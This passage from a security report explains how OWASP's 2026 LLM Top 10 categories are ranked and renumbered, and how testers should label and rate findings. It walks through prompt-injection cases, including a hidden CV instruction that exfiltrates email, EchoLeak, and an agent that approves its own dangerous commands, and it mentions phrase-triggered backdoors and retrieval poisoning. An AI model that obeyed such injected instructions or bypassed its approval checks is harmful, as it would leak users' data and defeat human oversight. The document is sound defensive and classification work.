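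Timing can restrict the attacker too. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two flaws that Google wants people to report in the AI bounty programme it launched in October 2025. In one, injected text makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, it makes an assistant summarise someone's email and send the summary to the attacker. A burglar probably needs the door to open on a particular night and may not get a second chance. An email thief can usually try again, so a 10% success rate protects the mailbox owner much less than the homeowner.

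An outside tester can't see how closely a firm watches its logs, so if they lower the severity because an attack worked in only 1 of 10 attempts, they are guessing whether anyone would notice the failed attempts.

### Reporting the rate beside the severity

The better solution is to base the severity band on the effect and report the reproduction count separately. CVSS 4.0 does something similar with its supplemental metrics, which each organisation can weigh as it likes, though none of them records a reproduction rate. A separate count is also easier to update. If the provider releases a new version of the model and the attack falls from 7 successes in 10 attempts to 1 in 10, the tester can change the count without rescoring the theft.

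The drawback is that a developer may sort a list by severity and ignore the count. A theft that works once in ten attempts would appear beside one that works every time. The developer can use the count to order findings within a band, but should first check whether the attacker can retry. "Critical, 1 of 10, failures leave no trace" could reasonably come before "critical, 5 of 10, first failure locks the account". The first attack has about a 96% chance of succeeding within 30 attempts, while the second has a 50% chance on the first attempt, and if it fails the attacker needs a new account.

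## What are the ten OWASP categories, and how are they ranked?

A finding needs a category as well as a severity band and a reproduction count, so that developers can see what kind of weakness it is and look for similar ones. Many testers take the category from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which lists ten risks in order of importance. OWASP based the ranking in the August 2026 edition 75% on a vote among practitioners and 25% on records of real incidents. The rank reflects how much a risk matters across the field, not how severe a particular finding is.

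### What the list is for

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes free guidance on software security. It is best known for its list of the ten main risks for web applications, and it first published a list for LLM applications in 2023. According to Respan's *owasp llm top 10* (2026), OWASP's documents have no legal force because it is neither a regulator nor a standards body, but auditors and corporate customers still treat them as a baseline. A company that sells a chatbot may therefore have to show a customer how it handles each of the ten LLM risks.

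The list names risks and suggests defences, and OWASP publishes separate guides for testing. The list covers models that work as components inside an application. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, covers the risks of models that can call tools, keep memory between sessions and initiate actions.

This boundary is hard to apply. Excessive Agency, third on the LLM list, mostly concerns models that can use tools, and the recruitment tool both reads CVs and sends email. According to Respan, OWASP advises reading both lists.

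### The ten categories

DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes how OWASP arranges the ten categories in three concentric rings. An attack enters through the outer ring, weaknesses in the middle ring help it spread or do more damage, and the resulting harm is at the centre.

The outer ring has three categories:

- Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026) covers input that makes a model act against the developer's intent, such as the hidden line in a CV. OWASP has widened it to include instructions hidden in images or audio. An injection that the application saves to its long-term memory also belongs here, and it can affect every later session.
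- Supply Chain (LLM04:2026) covers compromised components that a developer gets from someone else, such as models, datasets and software packages. A typical finding is a downloaded model file that runs an attacker's code when the application loads it. Coding assistants have added a newer risk. They sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it.
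- Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026) covers the corruption of a model, or of the data it learns from or retrieves. The finding might be a model that behaves normally until a certain phrase appears, so that routine tests miss the problem. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* points out that developers can't patch such a model. They have to check the data again and retrain the model, or replace it.

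The middle ring has four:

- Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026) means that an application gives a model more functions, permissions or freedom to act than the job requires. For example, the recruitment tool may need only to read its mailbox but also be able to delete messages. A tester can report this without attacking anything, because the unnecessary permission is itself the weakness.
- Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08:2026) covers leaks of text that the application gives the model but doesn't mean to show users, such as the system prompt or the descriptions of its tools. How serious the leak is depends on what the text contains.
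- Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09:2026) concern the search that chooses which documents the model reads. The application turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for documents whose numbers are close to those of the question. SC Media notes that if several customers share such a system, an attacker may be able to infer things about another customer's documents even when the login controls work. The number of results or the response time can be enough.
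- Improper Output Handling (LLM10:2026) means that an application passes the model's output to other software without checking it. If the output goes straight into a web page, it can run a script in the reader's browser, and if it goes into a command, it can run code on a server. OWASP has added programs that automatically load images mentioned in a reply.

The remaining three are at the centre:

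- Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02:2026) covers confidential data that reaches someone who isn't entitled to it. The data can leave through logs or requests to tools as well as through the model's replies. One of OWASP's examples is an attack from 2023 that made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduce more than 10,000 passages from its training data, at a cost of about $200.
- Unbounded Consumption (LLM06:2026) covers applications that let someone use too much computing power. An attacker might send one cheap request that makes an agent carry out hundreds of expensive operations, and the owner gets the bill. The category also includes copying a model by querying it many times.
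- Misinformation (LLM07:2026) covers output that is wrong but convincing enough for a person or a program to act on. In an example from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a coding assistant reports a critical vulnerability that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. Nobody has to attack the system for this to happen.

One attack can fall under several categories. In EchoLeak, the email with hidden instructions was a prompt injection, the image that loaded automatically was improper output handling, and the data theft was sensitive information disclosure. This overlap makes it harder to choose a category for a finding and to count incidents by category.

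### Why a category number needs its year

OWASP numbers the categories by rank, so a category's number changes when its rank does. If a report on the recruitment tool gives only "LLM06", the tool could be leaking data (2023 edition), have too much power (2025) or be at risk of running up a huge bill (2026). Only LLM01 has meant the same thing in all three editions.

This table, based on Respan's comparison, gives each 2026 category's older numbers, and its older name where that was substantially different. The 2023 column refers to version 1.1.

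| 2026 category | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | LLM02 | LLM06 |
| Excessive Agency | LLM03 | LLM06 | LLM08 |
| Supply Chain | LLM04 | LLM03 | LLM05 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | LLM05 | LLM04 | LLM03 (Training Data Poisoning) |
| Unbounded Consumption | LLM06 | LLM10 | LLM04 (Model Denial of Service) and LLM10 (Model Theft) |
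| Misinformation | LLM07 | LLM09 | LLM09 (Overreliance) |
| Hidden Context Exposure | LLM08 | LLM07 (System Prompt Leakage) | None |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM09 | LLM08 | None |
| Improper Output Handling | LLM10 | LLM05 | LLM02 |
| No single category | Parts of LLM03 and LLM04 | Parts of LLM06 and LLM03 | LLM07 (Insecure Plugin Design) |

A category that kept its name may still have changed in scope. In 2025, someone reporting insecure code written by an AI assistant might have found no obvious category for it, but OWASP now puts such code under Improper Output Handling. OWASP widened existing categories instead of adding new ones because it thought many narrow categories would fragment the list.

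The year in an edition's title isn't a reliable guide to its publication date, since the 2025 edition came out in November 2024. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found the 2026 edition on OWASP's resources page on 5 August, but the project's main page for the list still showed the 2025 categories as the latest version, and it hadn't changed a week later. Some reports written that month may therefore use the old numbers even though their writers checked the official site.

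### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks matter most, as they had for earlier editions. This time OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and sorted them with automatic classifiers. The records of 1,075 incidents, about 14%, lacked enough detail to use, which left 6,639.

Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, told the software security company ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking. The data still got only a quarter of the weight. In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leaders explain that "one noisy year of data" shouldn't overturn the judgement of people who do the work.

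The data has only a quarter of the weight, but it can change a category's rank when the vote and the data are far apart. Suppose OWASP had averaged each category's positions in the two, weighting the vote at 0.75 and the data at 0.25. If Misinformation was ninth in the vote and second in the data, its average would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2, or 7.25, which fits its final place of seventh.

The same calculation doesn't work for Prompt Injection. It was first in the vote but would have been eleventh at best on incidents alone, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure, which did about equally well in the vote and the data, would probably have ranked above it. OWASP therefore probably combined the two in some other way, perhaps by using scores instead of positions, so that a large lead in the vote could make up for a very low incident count.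 A published formula would settle the question and let others try different weights.

The vote and the data mostly agreed about Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth to third. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity backs the project, says in the OWASP (2026) announcement that they agree most clearly on this category, while Invicti says they fully agree only on Sensitive Information Disclosure. Both categories are in the top three. Unbounded Consumption rose the most, from tenth to sixth, and Help Net Security attributes this mainly to the voters, who now worry more about cost.

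Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the emphasis on agency. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. That may be true of an agent that maintains software, but a recruitment tool loses nothing useful if it can't delete email, and most cases of excessive agency are probably closer to the recruitment tool.

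### Does strong defence explain the missing injections?

OWASP says prompt injection is rare in the records because of a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes the OWASP report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database."

There is some evidence for this. In the tests described earlier, attackers rarely succeeded against the best-defended models. But they nearly always succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron model, so strong defence can't explain a lack of incidents in applications that use a similarly vulnerable model.

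The explanation also doesn't fit well with OWASP's own pessimism about prevention. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Both claims could be true if companies mostly limit the damage. Injections might then often succeed without doing anything worth reporting, and the low count would show that containment works but not that injection is hard.

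There are at least three other possible explanations. One is that the classifiers may have sorted incidents by their effect. If they put a case like EchoLeak under disclosure, they would not count the injection that caused it, and more injections would mean more recorded disclosures.

Public databases also miss many injections for reasons unrelated to defence. Flaws in one company's own chatbot usually have no CVE record, and the victims of an attack like ShadowLeak may never find out about it.

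Finally, the voters may overestimate injection, which is the best-known weakness of language models and easy to demonstrate. Attackers may often have simpler ways of getting what they want. Invicti's conclusion that low counts "mean the defenses are working" goes too far, because OWASP's explanation is only one of several that fit those counts.

The easiest way to test them would be to have people read a random sample of the classified incidents and record the cause and effect of each separately. If 60 of 200 disclosure incidents began with an injection, the true share would probably be between 24% and 37%. Injection would then be much more common than the ranking by incidents implied, and the difference would be due to how the incidents were sorted, not to the defence.

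Testing the defence explanation requires data on failed attacks, which public databases don't contain. Companies could publish how many injection attempts they detect and how many succeed. Many blocked attempts and few successes would support OWASP, while few attempts would suggest that attackers aren't very interested. These figures would leave out unnoticed attacks, so they would be more convincing alongside authorised tests of the same applications.

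Comparing companies would also help. If defences are keeping injections out of the records, companies with weak defences should have clearly more incidents than similar companies with strong ones, and a company's incidents should fall after it adds protection. If the rates are about the same, something else is the reason.

### Why misinformation ranked so differently

By contrast, voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, while the incident data put it near the top. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list. According to OWASP, wrong answers turn into wrong actions more often than the voters assumed. Invicti thinks many teams still judge the risk by how people used language models in the past. In newer applications, an answer may trigger a tool or be passed to another agent, so a mistake can become an action before anyone checks it.

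Invicti thinks even seventh place is probably too low, which may be right for applications that act on their output automatically. But the data support this less than they seem to, because a raw count gives every incident equal weight, whether a chatbot invents a refund policy or an assistant leaks a mailbox. Wrong answers are also more likely than a quiet theft to end up in a public database, because they are common, need no attacker and are easy for the people affected to notice.

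The voters may also have been judging something slightly different from what the data measure. Many security specialists would see a wrong answer from a model as a product-quality problem for someone else to handle. Advait Patel, a security engineer who has created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote shows what practitioners worry about and the data show what has caused harm. Neither should be treated as the standard for judging the other.

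Miessler criticized the data behind earlier OWASP rankings in *owasp top 10 lists are art not science*. He describes a conversation with a former project leader who offered to let critics check the formulas in his spreadsheet. Miessler, who has led an OWASP project himself, replied that the problem was the data, not the formulas. The companies that supplied the data looked for different flaws and recorded them in different ways, so the numbers were "highly skewed" before anyone calculated anything. The 2026 incidents come from public databases instead of company submissions, which removes one source of bias, but those databases have their own gaps, so giving the data only a quarter of the weight seems sensible for now.

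### Rank is not severity

A finding's OWASP number doesn't show how serious the finding is, so repairing findings in numerical order can put harmless ones ahead of severe ones. MITRE's chatbot that answers in pirate verse has a harmless prompt injection, which belongs to the top category. HackerDNA lists two flaws with CVSS scores of 9.3 under the ninth category, one in the database software Milvus and the other in the document-search program RAGFlow.

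A risk can fall in rank without becoming smaller. Improper Output Handling dropped from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened the category, and it can still let an attacker run code on a server. Patel says it dropped because the risks above it became more urgent, while HackerDNA says it dropped because developers already know how to fix it. If HackerDNA is right, the low rank partly reflects how easy the problem is to fix, and doesn't mean less risk for a company that hasn't fixed it.

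The ranking also can't show which risks a particular application has. A chatbot that doesn't search any documents probably has no vector and embedding weaknesses, and the recruitment tool may be far more exposed to Excessive Agency than to any other category. The order is more useful for planning training or dividing a testing budget before any findings exist. Once there is a finding, its effect determines its severity, and its category helps the developer see what kind of repair to look for.

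## How is a finding assigned to an OWASP category?

A tester can list the steps of an attack, match each step to an OWASP category, and choose as the main label the category whose fix would stop the attack. The other matching categories become secondary labels. One attack often matches several categories because some of OWASP's ten risks are causes and others are effects, so two careful testers can label the same finding differently.

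### Why one attack fits several categories

Among the OWASP categories, Prompt Injection is a cause, Sensitive Information Disclosure is an effect, and Excessive Agency and Improper Output Handling are conditions that let a misled model do damage. Supply Chain is defined by who made the faulty component, so almost any flaw in a downloaded package can fall under it.

If a hidden line in a CV makes a recruitment tool email the contents of its mailbox to an applicant, the finding fits three OWASP categories: prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2026 guidance emphasises that the risks increasingly overlap.

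OWASP separates some neighbouring categories. Respan explains that Excessive Agency applies whatever made the model misbehave, such as an attack or an ambiguous request, and that checks on the model's input belong under Prompt Injection, not Improper Output Handling. These distinctions help a tester match a step to a category, but they don't determine which of several correct labels should come first.

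### A procedure for choosing the main category

The procedure below is a synthesis, not an OWASP rule. The closest precedent is AWS's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, a page for a sample project. It requires exactly one OWASP code for each security risk and puts any others in a second field. The procedure here chooses the main code based on the repair, because a category is most useful to a developer who is looking for a fix.

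1. Check that the finding belongs on the list at all. If someone can break into a chatbot through its login page without involving the model, OWASP's list for web applications fits better.
2. Write the attack as short steps, from the attacker's first action to the harm.
3. Match each step to a category, and leave a step blank if none fits.
4. For each category, ask what repair it suggests and whether the attack would still work afterwards, even with different wording. The category with the most dependable repair is the primary one.
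5. List the others as secondary, and give the edition with every number.

For the CV injection, the steps are:

- An applicant uploads a CV that contains a hidden instruction.
- A recruiter asks a question, and the model reads the CV and follows the instruction (Prompt Injection).
- The tool emails an outside address without anyone's approval (Excessive Agency).
- The applicant receives private messages (Sensitive Information Disclosure).

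A better injection filter might stop this CV but miss a reworded one. If the tool needs approval to email outsiders, the CV's wording matters little. The primary category is therefore Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026), with LLM01:2026 and LLM02:2026 as secondary categories.

A different exit route can change the category. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image that loaded automatically, so the most dependable fix was to change how the application displayed the model's output. Its primary category would be Improper Output Handling (LLM10:2026), although both attacks began with an injection.

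Under this rule, prompt injection will seldom be the primary category because nobody can fully repair it. A manager who counts only primary labels could conclude that injections are rare, so any count should include the secondary labels too.

Category numbers can change between editions, and even specialists sometimes use the old ones. Lambros and Wilson (2026), who both help lead the OWASP project, do so in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They call Hidden Context Exposure LLM07, but it is LLM08 in the published 2026 edition. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index of more than 7,000 incidents, also charts them by the 2025 categories.

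### Labelling by entry point or by effect

A team could instead label every attack by how it starts. Testers seldom disagree about how the attacker's text got in, and a company learns which of its inputs attackers use. But MITRE's pirate verse and a stolen mailbox would then have the same label, and that label would point the developer to the part of the problem that is hardest to fix.

Labelling a finding by its effect suits a privacy team, which needs to know that personal data leaked, however it happened. It helps developers less, because an injection that steals mail and a log file that exposes customers' names would both be labelled Sensitive Information Disclosure but need completely different fixes.

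A team can label findings by cause or by effect, as long as it applies the same rule to every finding and states that rule in its reports. If half the team labels causes and the other half labels effects, the totals for each category are meaningless.

### Six findings and their labels

All the numbers in this table refer to the 2026 edition.

| Finding | Primary | Secondary | Repair that decides it |
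|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a CV makes the recruitment tool email private messages to an applicant | LLM03 Excessive Agency | LLM01, LLM02 | Require approval for email to outsiders |
| A data assistant writes formulas, and the program runs them unchecked, including ones that contain system commands | LLM10 Improper Output Handling | LLM01, if an attacker's text shaped the formula | Allow only a fixed set of harmless operations |
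| A reworded request gets a shopping assistant to swear, with no further effect | LLM01 Prompt Injection | None | Adjust the filter, if the owner thinks it worthwhile |
| A chatbot reveals its system prompt, which contains a database password | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | LLM02 | Change the password and keep it out of the prompt |
| An outsider adds false pages to the documents that a support chatbot searches, and the chatbot repeats them | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM07 | Control who can add documents |
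| A downloaded tool package lets a crafted prompt run code without the required approval | LLM04 Supply Chain | LLM01, LLM03 | Install the corrected version |

Excessive Agency is the better primary category for the CV injection, because requiring a recruiter's approval before the tool sends email would stop the theft in most cases, even if the tool's job is to write to applicants. Prompt Injection is also a reasonable choice. A tester might argue that the hidden instruction is the only hostile part of the chain and that sending email is a feature. That argument is stronger if the tool would be useless without email.

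Like the formula example, a real flaw in Langroid, a toolkit for building LLM applications, involved running the model's output as code. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could get the model to put a malicious expression in a field that the program then evaluated. This is Improper Output Handling because the program should have checked the model's text first. If the developers had deliberately given the model a tool for running commands, Excessive Agency would fit better.

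Some flaws could be assigned to either category. MoviePilot, a media-management program, gave its AI agent a tool for running commands. According to the CVE record, text planted on a web page could make the model call the tool and set the option that confirms dangerous commands. One tester could choose Improper Output Handling, because the program checked the model's text only against a weak list of forbidden commands before passing it to the operating system. Another could choose Excessive Agency, because the model could approve its own request. Excessive Agency seems the better choice, since requiring a confirmation that only a person can give would stop the attack whatever the command looked like.

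Testers may disagree about whether the shopping assistant finding needs a category at all. It fits Prompt Injection because the user's text changed the model's behaviour in a way the developer didn't intend. The report should put the severity band (informational) next to the label.

The password in the system prompt belongs to both LLM02 (Sensitive Information Disclosure) and Hidden Context Exposure. Invicti notes that credentials in hidden text are themselves a disclosure of sensitive information, and a tester who thinks mainly about the password would put LLM02 first. Hidden Context Exposure leads more directly to the repair, because for that category OWASP advises assuming that users can discover everything in the prompt.

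The poisoned document store is probably the hardest of the six to categorize. If the planted pages contain false facts, Data and Model Poisoning fits. If they contain instructions for the model, Prompt Injection also applies. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses applies if the attacker exploits the search, for example by crafting a page whose numerical representation is close to those of many questions. Respan points out that such attacks can work even when the page contains no instructions. A tester who has only seen the chatbot's wrong answer can't tell which of these applies and has to inspect the stored document.

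The category for the tool package's flaw depends on who receives the finding. For a company that uses the package, the primary category is supply chain, because the flaw came from a supplier and the repair is an upgrade. For the package's developers, who have to repair the failed approval check themselves, it is Excessive Agency. A finding sent to both should include both labels and explain which applies to whom.

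### What happened when researchers labelled real flaws

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned LLM-related components. They removed those for packages unrelated to language models, which left 260, and drew a random sample of 100. Two of the researchers independently labelled each advisory with one or more categories, using the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10 and a written guideline.

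The two raters agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then settled their differences by discussion. In the end, 63 advisories had one category and 37 had several.

| Category | Advisories, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply Chain | 44 |
| Excessive Agency | 20 |
| Prompt Injection | 18 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 |
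| Unbounded Consumption | 17 |
| Improper Output Handling | 12 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 |
| System Prompt Leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

Supply Chain is so common partly because every advisory concerned a published package that other software can depend on. The same flaws would probably be distributed differently across the categories if they were viewed from inside those packages.

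Prompt injection was rarely the only category assigned to an advisory. Of the 18 injection advisories, ten also involved improper output handling, ten involved excessive agency, and seven involved both, so 13 involved at least one of the two. If the researchers had given each advisory a single label based on how it was fixed, most of the 18 would not have been listed as prompt injection.

How incidents are categorized bears on the dispute about why prompt injection is so rare in OWASP's incident data. According to Lambros and Wilson, three language models each assigned every incident to a single category. A person then checked 1,200 of the labels, first choosing a category without seeing the models' answers and then making a final decision after seeing them. The first choice differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, and the final decision overrode the consensus in 553 cases, or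 46%. In about 350 cases, then, the reviewer apparently switched to the models' answer. The models' labels may have reflected something the reviewer had missed, or seeing the labels may have influenced the reviewer.

The errors were concentrated in particular categories. When the models assigned Prompt Injection or Supply Chain, they were right about 93% of the time. Hidden Context Exposure labels were right 31% of the time, because attackers often extract hidden text to write a better injection, and the models mixed up the two. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses labels were right only 13% of the time, mostly because the models mixed up this category with data poisoning. The same overlaps make the leaked prompt and the poisoned store hard to classify.

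The paper gives no accuracy figures for incidents from its database of AI harms, which supplied much of the Misinformation category. One of its examples is a political deepfake video, which fits the candidate categories for misinformation, deliberate misuse of AI and attacks through images. The high rank of Misinformation in the incident data therefore depends partly on which label the models assigned to incidents like this.

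One reviewer, who is also an author, checked all 1,200 labels, so the study can't show how often two people would agree. The paper is exploratory and has not been peer reviewed. Still, the contrast with the study by Shifat and colleagues suggests that labelling is more consistent when labellers have a written guideline and can use several labels, although the two studies also used different records and labellers.

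Lambros and Wilson also confirm that the ranking combined scores from the vote and the incident data on a common scale, rather than combining rank positions. The incident data for Data and Model Poisoning, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses and Unbounded Consumption were too weak to use, so the vote alone decided their places. Lambros and Wilson say about 29 people scored the risks, whereas Invicti describes the vote as the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. These figures may refer to different things.

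Ma and colleagues examined 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source AI components. Only 116 were related to LLM systems, and in just 41 did the attack need the model to do something. The study did not use OWASP's categories, but 34 of the 41 would fall under Improper Output Handling, because a program ran, displayed or processed the model's output unsafely. In the other seven, the model chose a tool or filled in its settings. OWASP ranks Improper Output Handling last, yet 21 of the 41 flaws were critical, and at least 14 of those were output-handling flaws.

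### Adding a CWE number and an ATLAS technique

An OWASP category is too broad to identify the mistake in the code, so a finding also needs a CWE number. Prompt injection is CWE-1427, which MITRE allows for classifying real vulnerabilities but still lists as incomplete. A separate entry, CWE-1426, covers products that fail to check what a model generates.

Only 19 CVE records listed CWE-1427 in autumn 2026, and some of their titles mention command injection or a bypassed approval step instead of prompt injection. In the sample from Shifat and colleagues, the weaknesses that most often accompanied Prompt Injection were the older CWE-77 (command injection) and CWE-79 (cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's script in someone's browser). Searching the CVE catalogue for CWE-1427 would therefore miss many injections.

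The older CWE numbers are still accurate. Shifat and colleagues describe a flaw in spacy-llm, a text-processing package, that allowed code injection through a prompt template. Its number, CWE-94, correctly identifies the programming mistake but doesn't show that a prompt was involved, which the OWASP category does. A finding can also have two CWE numbers if two pieces of code are at fault.

MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its number for prompt injection is AML.T0051. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, a guide to combining these schemes, pairs that number with OWASP's first category. ATLAS numbers are mainly useful to people who monitor systems for attacks. A finding that doesn't involve an attack, such as an unnecessary permission, may not need one.

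The table lists suggested codes for the same six findings. Other choices are possible, especially in the last column, which applies only if the application is an agent.

| Finding | CWE | ATLAS | OWASP agentic category |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV that steals mail | CWE-1427 | AML.T0051, prompt injection | ASI01, agent goal hijack |
| Formulas run as code | CWE-94 | AML.T0051, if an attacker injected text | ASI05, unexpected code execution |
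| Swearing assistant | None | AML.T0054, jailbreak | None |
| Password in the system prompt | CWE-798, hard-coded credentials | AML.T0056, system prompt extraction | None |
| Poisoned document store | Depends on how the attacker got write access | AML.T0070, poisoning of a retrieval store | ASI06, memory and context poisoning |
| Faulty tool package | CWE-1427, as Amazon chose for its package | AML.T0051 | ASI04, agentic supply chain |

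### When the agentic list fits better

The categories in OWASP's agentic list are numbered ASI01 to ASI10. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, they include misusing a tool, abusing privileges and pursuing a goal that an attacker has substituted.

The agentic list is the better primary choice if the finding depends on several actions over time. Suppose an attacker gets an agent to save a false note, and a week later the agent relies on the note to approve a payment. ASI06 describes this more precisely than Prompt Injection does, and the developer should examine the agent's memory first. The agentic list is also the better choice when one agent misleads another, because the LLM list has no category for that.

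Most findings near the boundary should have a label from each list. OWASP gave eight incidents categories from both lists in its review of incidents from early 2026, according to the news site Claw Times. There is also a little evidence that the LLM list alone fits agents poorly. When Lambros and Wilson applied their method to 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected, it reproduced only 26% of the labels.

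### The appendix to the 2026 edition

The 2025 edition listed related frameworks separately under each risk. OWASP replaced these lists in 2026 with one appendix, which maps all ten risks to nine frameworks and records the version of each. Invicti names the nine:

- CWE, for types of weakness
- MITRE ATLAS and MITRE ATT&CK, for attackers' techniques against AI systems and ordinary computer networks
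- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and NIST AI 600-1, its companion for generative AI
- the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body
- OWASP's own agentic list, its guide to data security for generative AI, and AIVSS

Fixed versions help because an ATLAS or CWE entry can change after a report is published. A tester who copies a code from the appendix should also copy the version.

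The appendix is a starting point for labelling a finding, but it can't replace reading the finding, because one category can correspond to many kinds of mistake. The 44 Supply Chain advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled involved 37 different CWE numbers, and the most common, for command injection, occurred nine times. Someone who took a CWE number from a table of categories would often get the wrong one.

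Companies that also have to satisfy auditors can use OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks, including ISO standards and the EU's AI Act. Once the tester has chosen a category, a compliance team can use the crosswalk to find the control that the finding calls into question.

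## Do different people rate the same finding alike?

People often rate the same finding differently, and many later change their own ratings. In a study of ordinary software flaws, 68% of security professionals changed their severity rating for at least one of two flaws when they scored them again nine months later. Raters agreed much more in a 2026 test on AI agents, where they had detailed rules to follow. Most disagreements come from a few questions, such as which system lost the data, and a different answer to one of them can move a finding into another severity band.

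### Professionals and ordinary software flaws

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who score vulnerabilities with CVSS at work and had an average of 6.5 years' experience doing so. Each person scored four of eight flaws under version 3.1. The researchers focused on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, three metrics that experienced scorers had told them cause arguments.

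Participants agreed least on Scope. For every flaw on which the researchers checked it, about 60% chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." On the study's measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, Scope scored between 0.04 and 0.08.

Participants also disagreed about the attack vector, or how an attack reaches its target. For an Adobe Acrobat flaw triggered by a malicious document, about 60% chose Local and 40% chose Network. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, 70% chose Network and 30% chose Local.

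The disagreement about user interaction is the most relevant to language models. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker leaves a script on a web page, and it runs in the browser of anyone who visits. In its published examples, FIRST rates this as requiring user interaction because the victim has to open the page, but only 58% of participants chose that rating. An indirect prompt injection is very similar, since the victim only has to ask an assistant an ordinary question.

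Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their flaws again. Across the four flaws rescored, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) were in a different band. Of these, 27 were higher and 24 lower, so the changes look more like chance than people learning to be stricter. Two of the four flaws were borderline, such as a web server that reveals its software version, and some participants thought these shouldn't get a score at all. But the Acrobat flaw is a real vulnerability, and 12 of 27 people still changed its band.

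Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how well people scored. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, though this may be because careful people are more likely to consult them. About 30% of participants had never consulted them.

### Do the scales separate attacks on language models?

A scale can also fail by giving every attack much the same score. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) scored 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types, using CVSS, OWASP's risk rating method, SSVC and DREAD. DREAD is an older method that averages five ratings out of 10, including damage and ease of exploitation. They concluded that the scores varied little and that existing scales suit attacks on language models poorly.

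Their results for the eight prompt injections support this only partly.

| Scale | Results for eight prompt injections |
|---|---|
| CVSS 3 | 5 medium, 2 high, 1 critical (5.9 to 9.3) |
| DREAD | 2 medium, 6 high (6.2 to 8.0) |
| OWASP risk rating | 2 medium, 4 high, 2 critical |
| SSVC | 7 "immediate", 1 "defer" |

SSVC hardly separated the attacks, but CVSS spread them over three severity bands. Every prompt injection had the same value on four of the eight CVSS metrics, because all of them came over the network, needed no privileges, had a high impact on integrity and didn't affect availability. The spread therefore came entirely from the other four metrics, which include Scope and User Interaction. Both are among the metrics that Wunder's professionals couldn't agree on, so some of the spread may reflect differences between raters rather than between attacks.

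The study can't show how well people agree, because three language models did the scoring. The researchers averaged the models' scores and questioned those that seemed wrong. For example, GPT-4o first rated one type of jailbreak as having no effect on integrity, then changed its answer after the researchers asked a leading question.

*SkillVetBench* (2026) reports much lower scores than the earlier study for malicious skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. Under CVSS 4.0, skills that contained prompt injections averaged 3.57 and those that exposed data averaged 1.84, both in the low band. The eight prompt injections in the earlier study averaged 7.1. The samples and the CVSS versions differ, so neither average shows how serious prompt injection is in general. *SkillVetBench* also used a language model to rate the skills from 0 to 3 on five new dimensions. On one of these, the averages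 for all seven malicious categories fell between 2.00 and 2.19, so a scale designed for AI agents can also fail to distinguish between types of attack.

Two testers who use different scales may seem to disagree about a finding even when they agree on all the facts. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found almost no agreement beyond chance between CVSS and three other systems, including EPSS and SSVC, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0. This is less alarming given that the systems aren't meant to measure the same thing.

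### A test of AIVSS with human raters

The best result for human raters comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), which examined a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments for users. One rater had scored the protocol's threats with AIVSS. Eight other people from universities and companies then rated 25 of the threats. Each of them rated the same five threats and one of two batches of ten. They filled in the CVSS 4.0 metrics and the ten agent factors, and the researchers calculated the scores.

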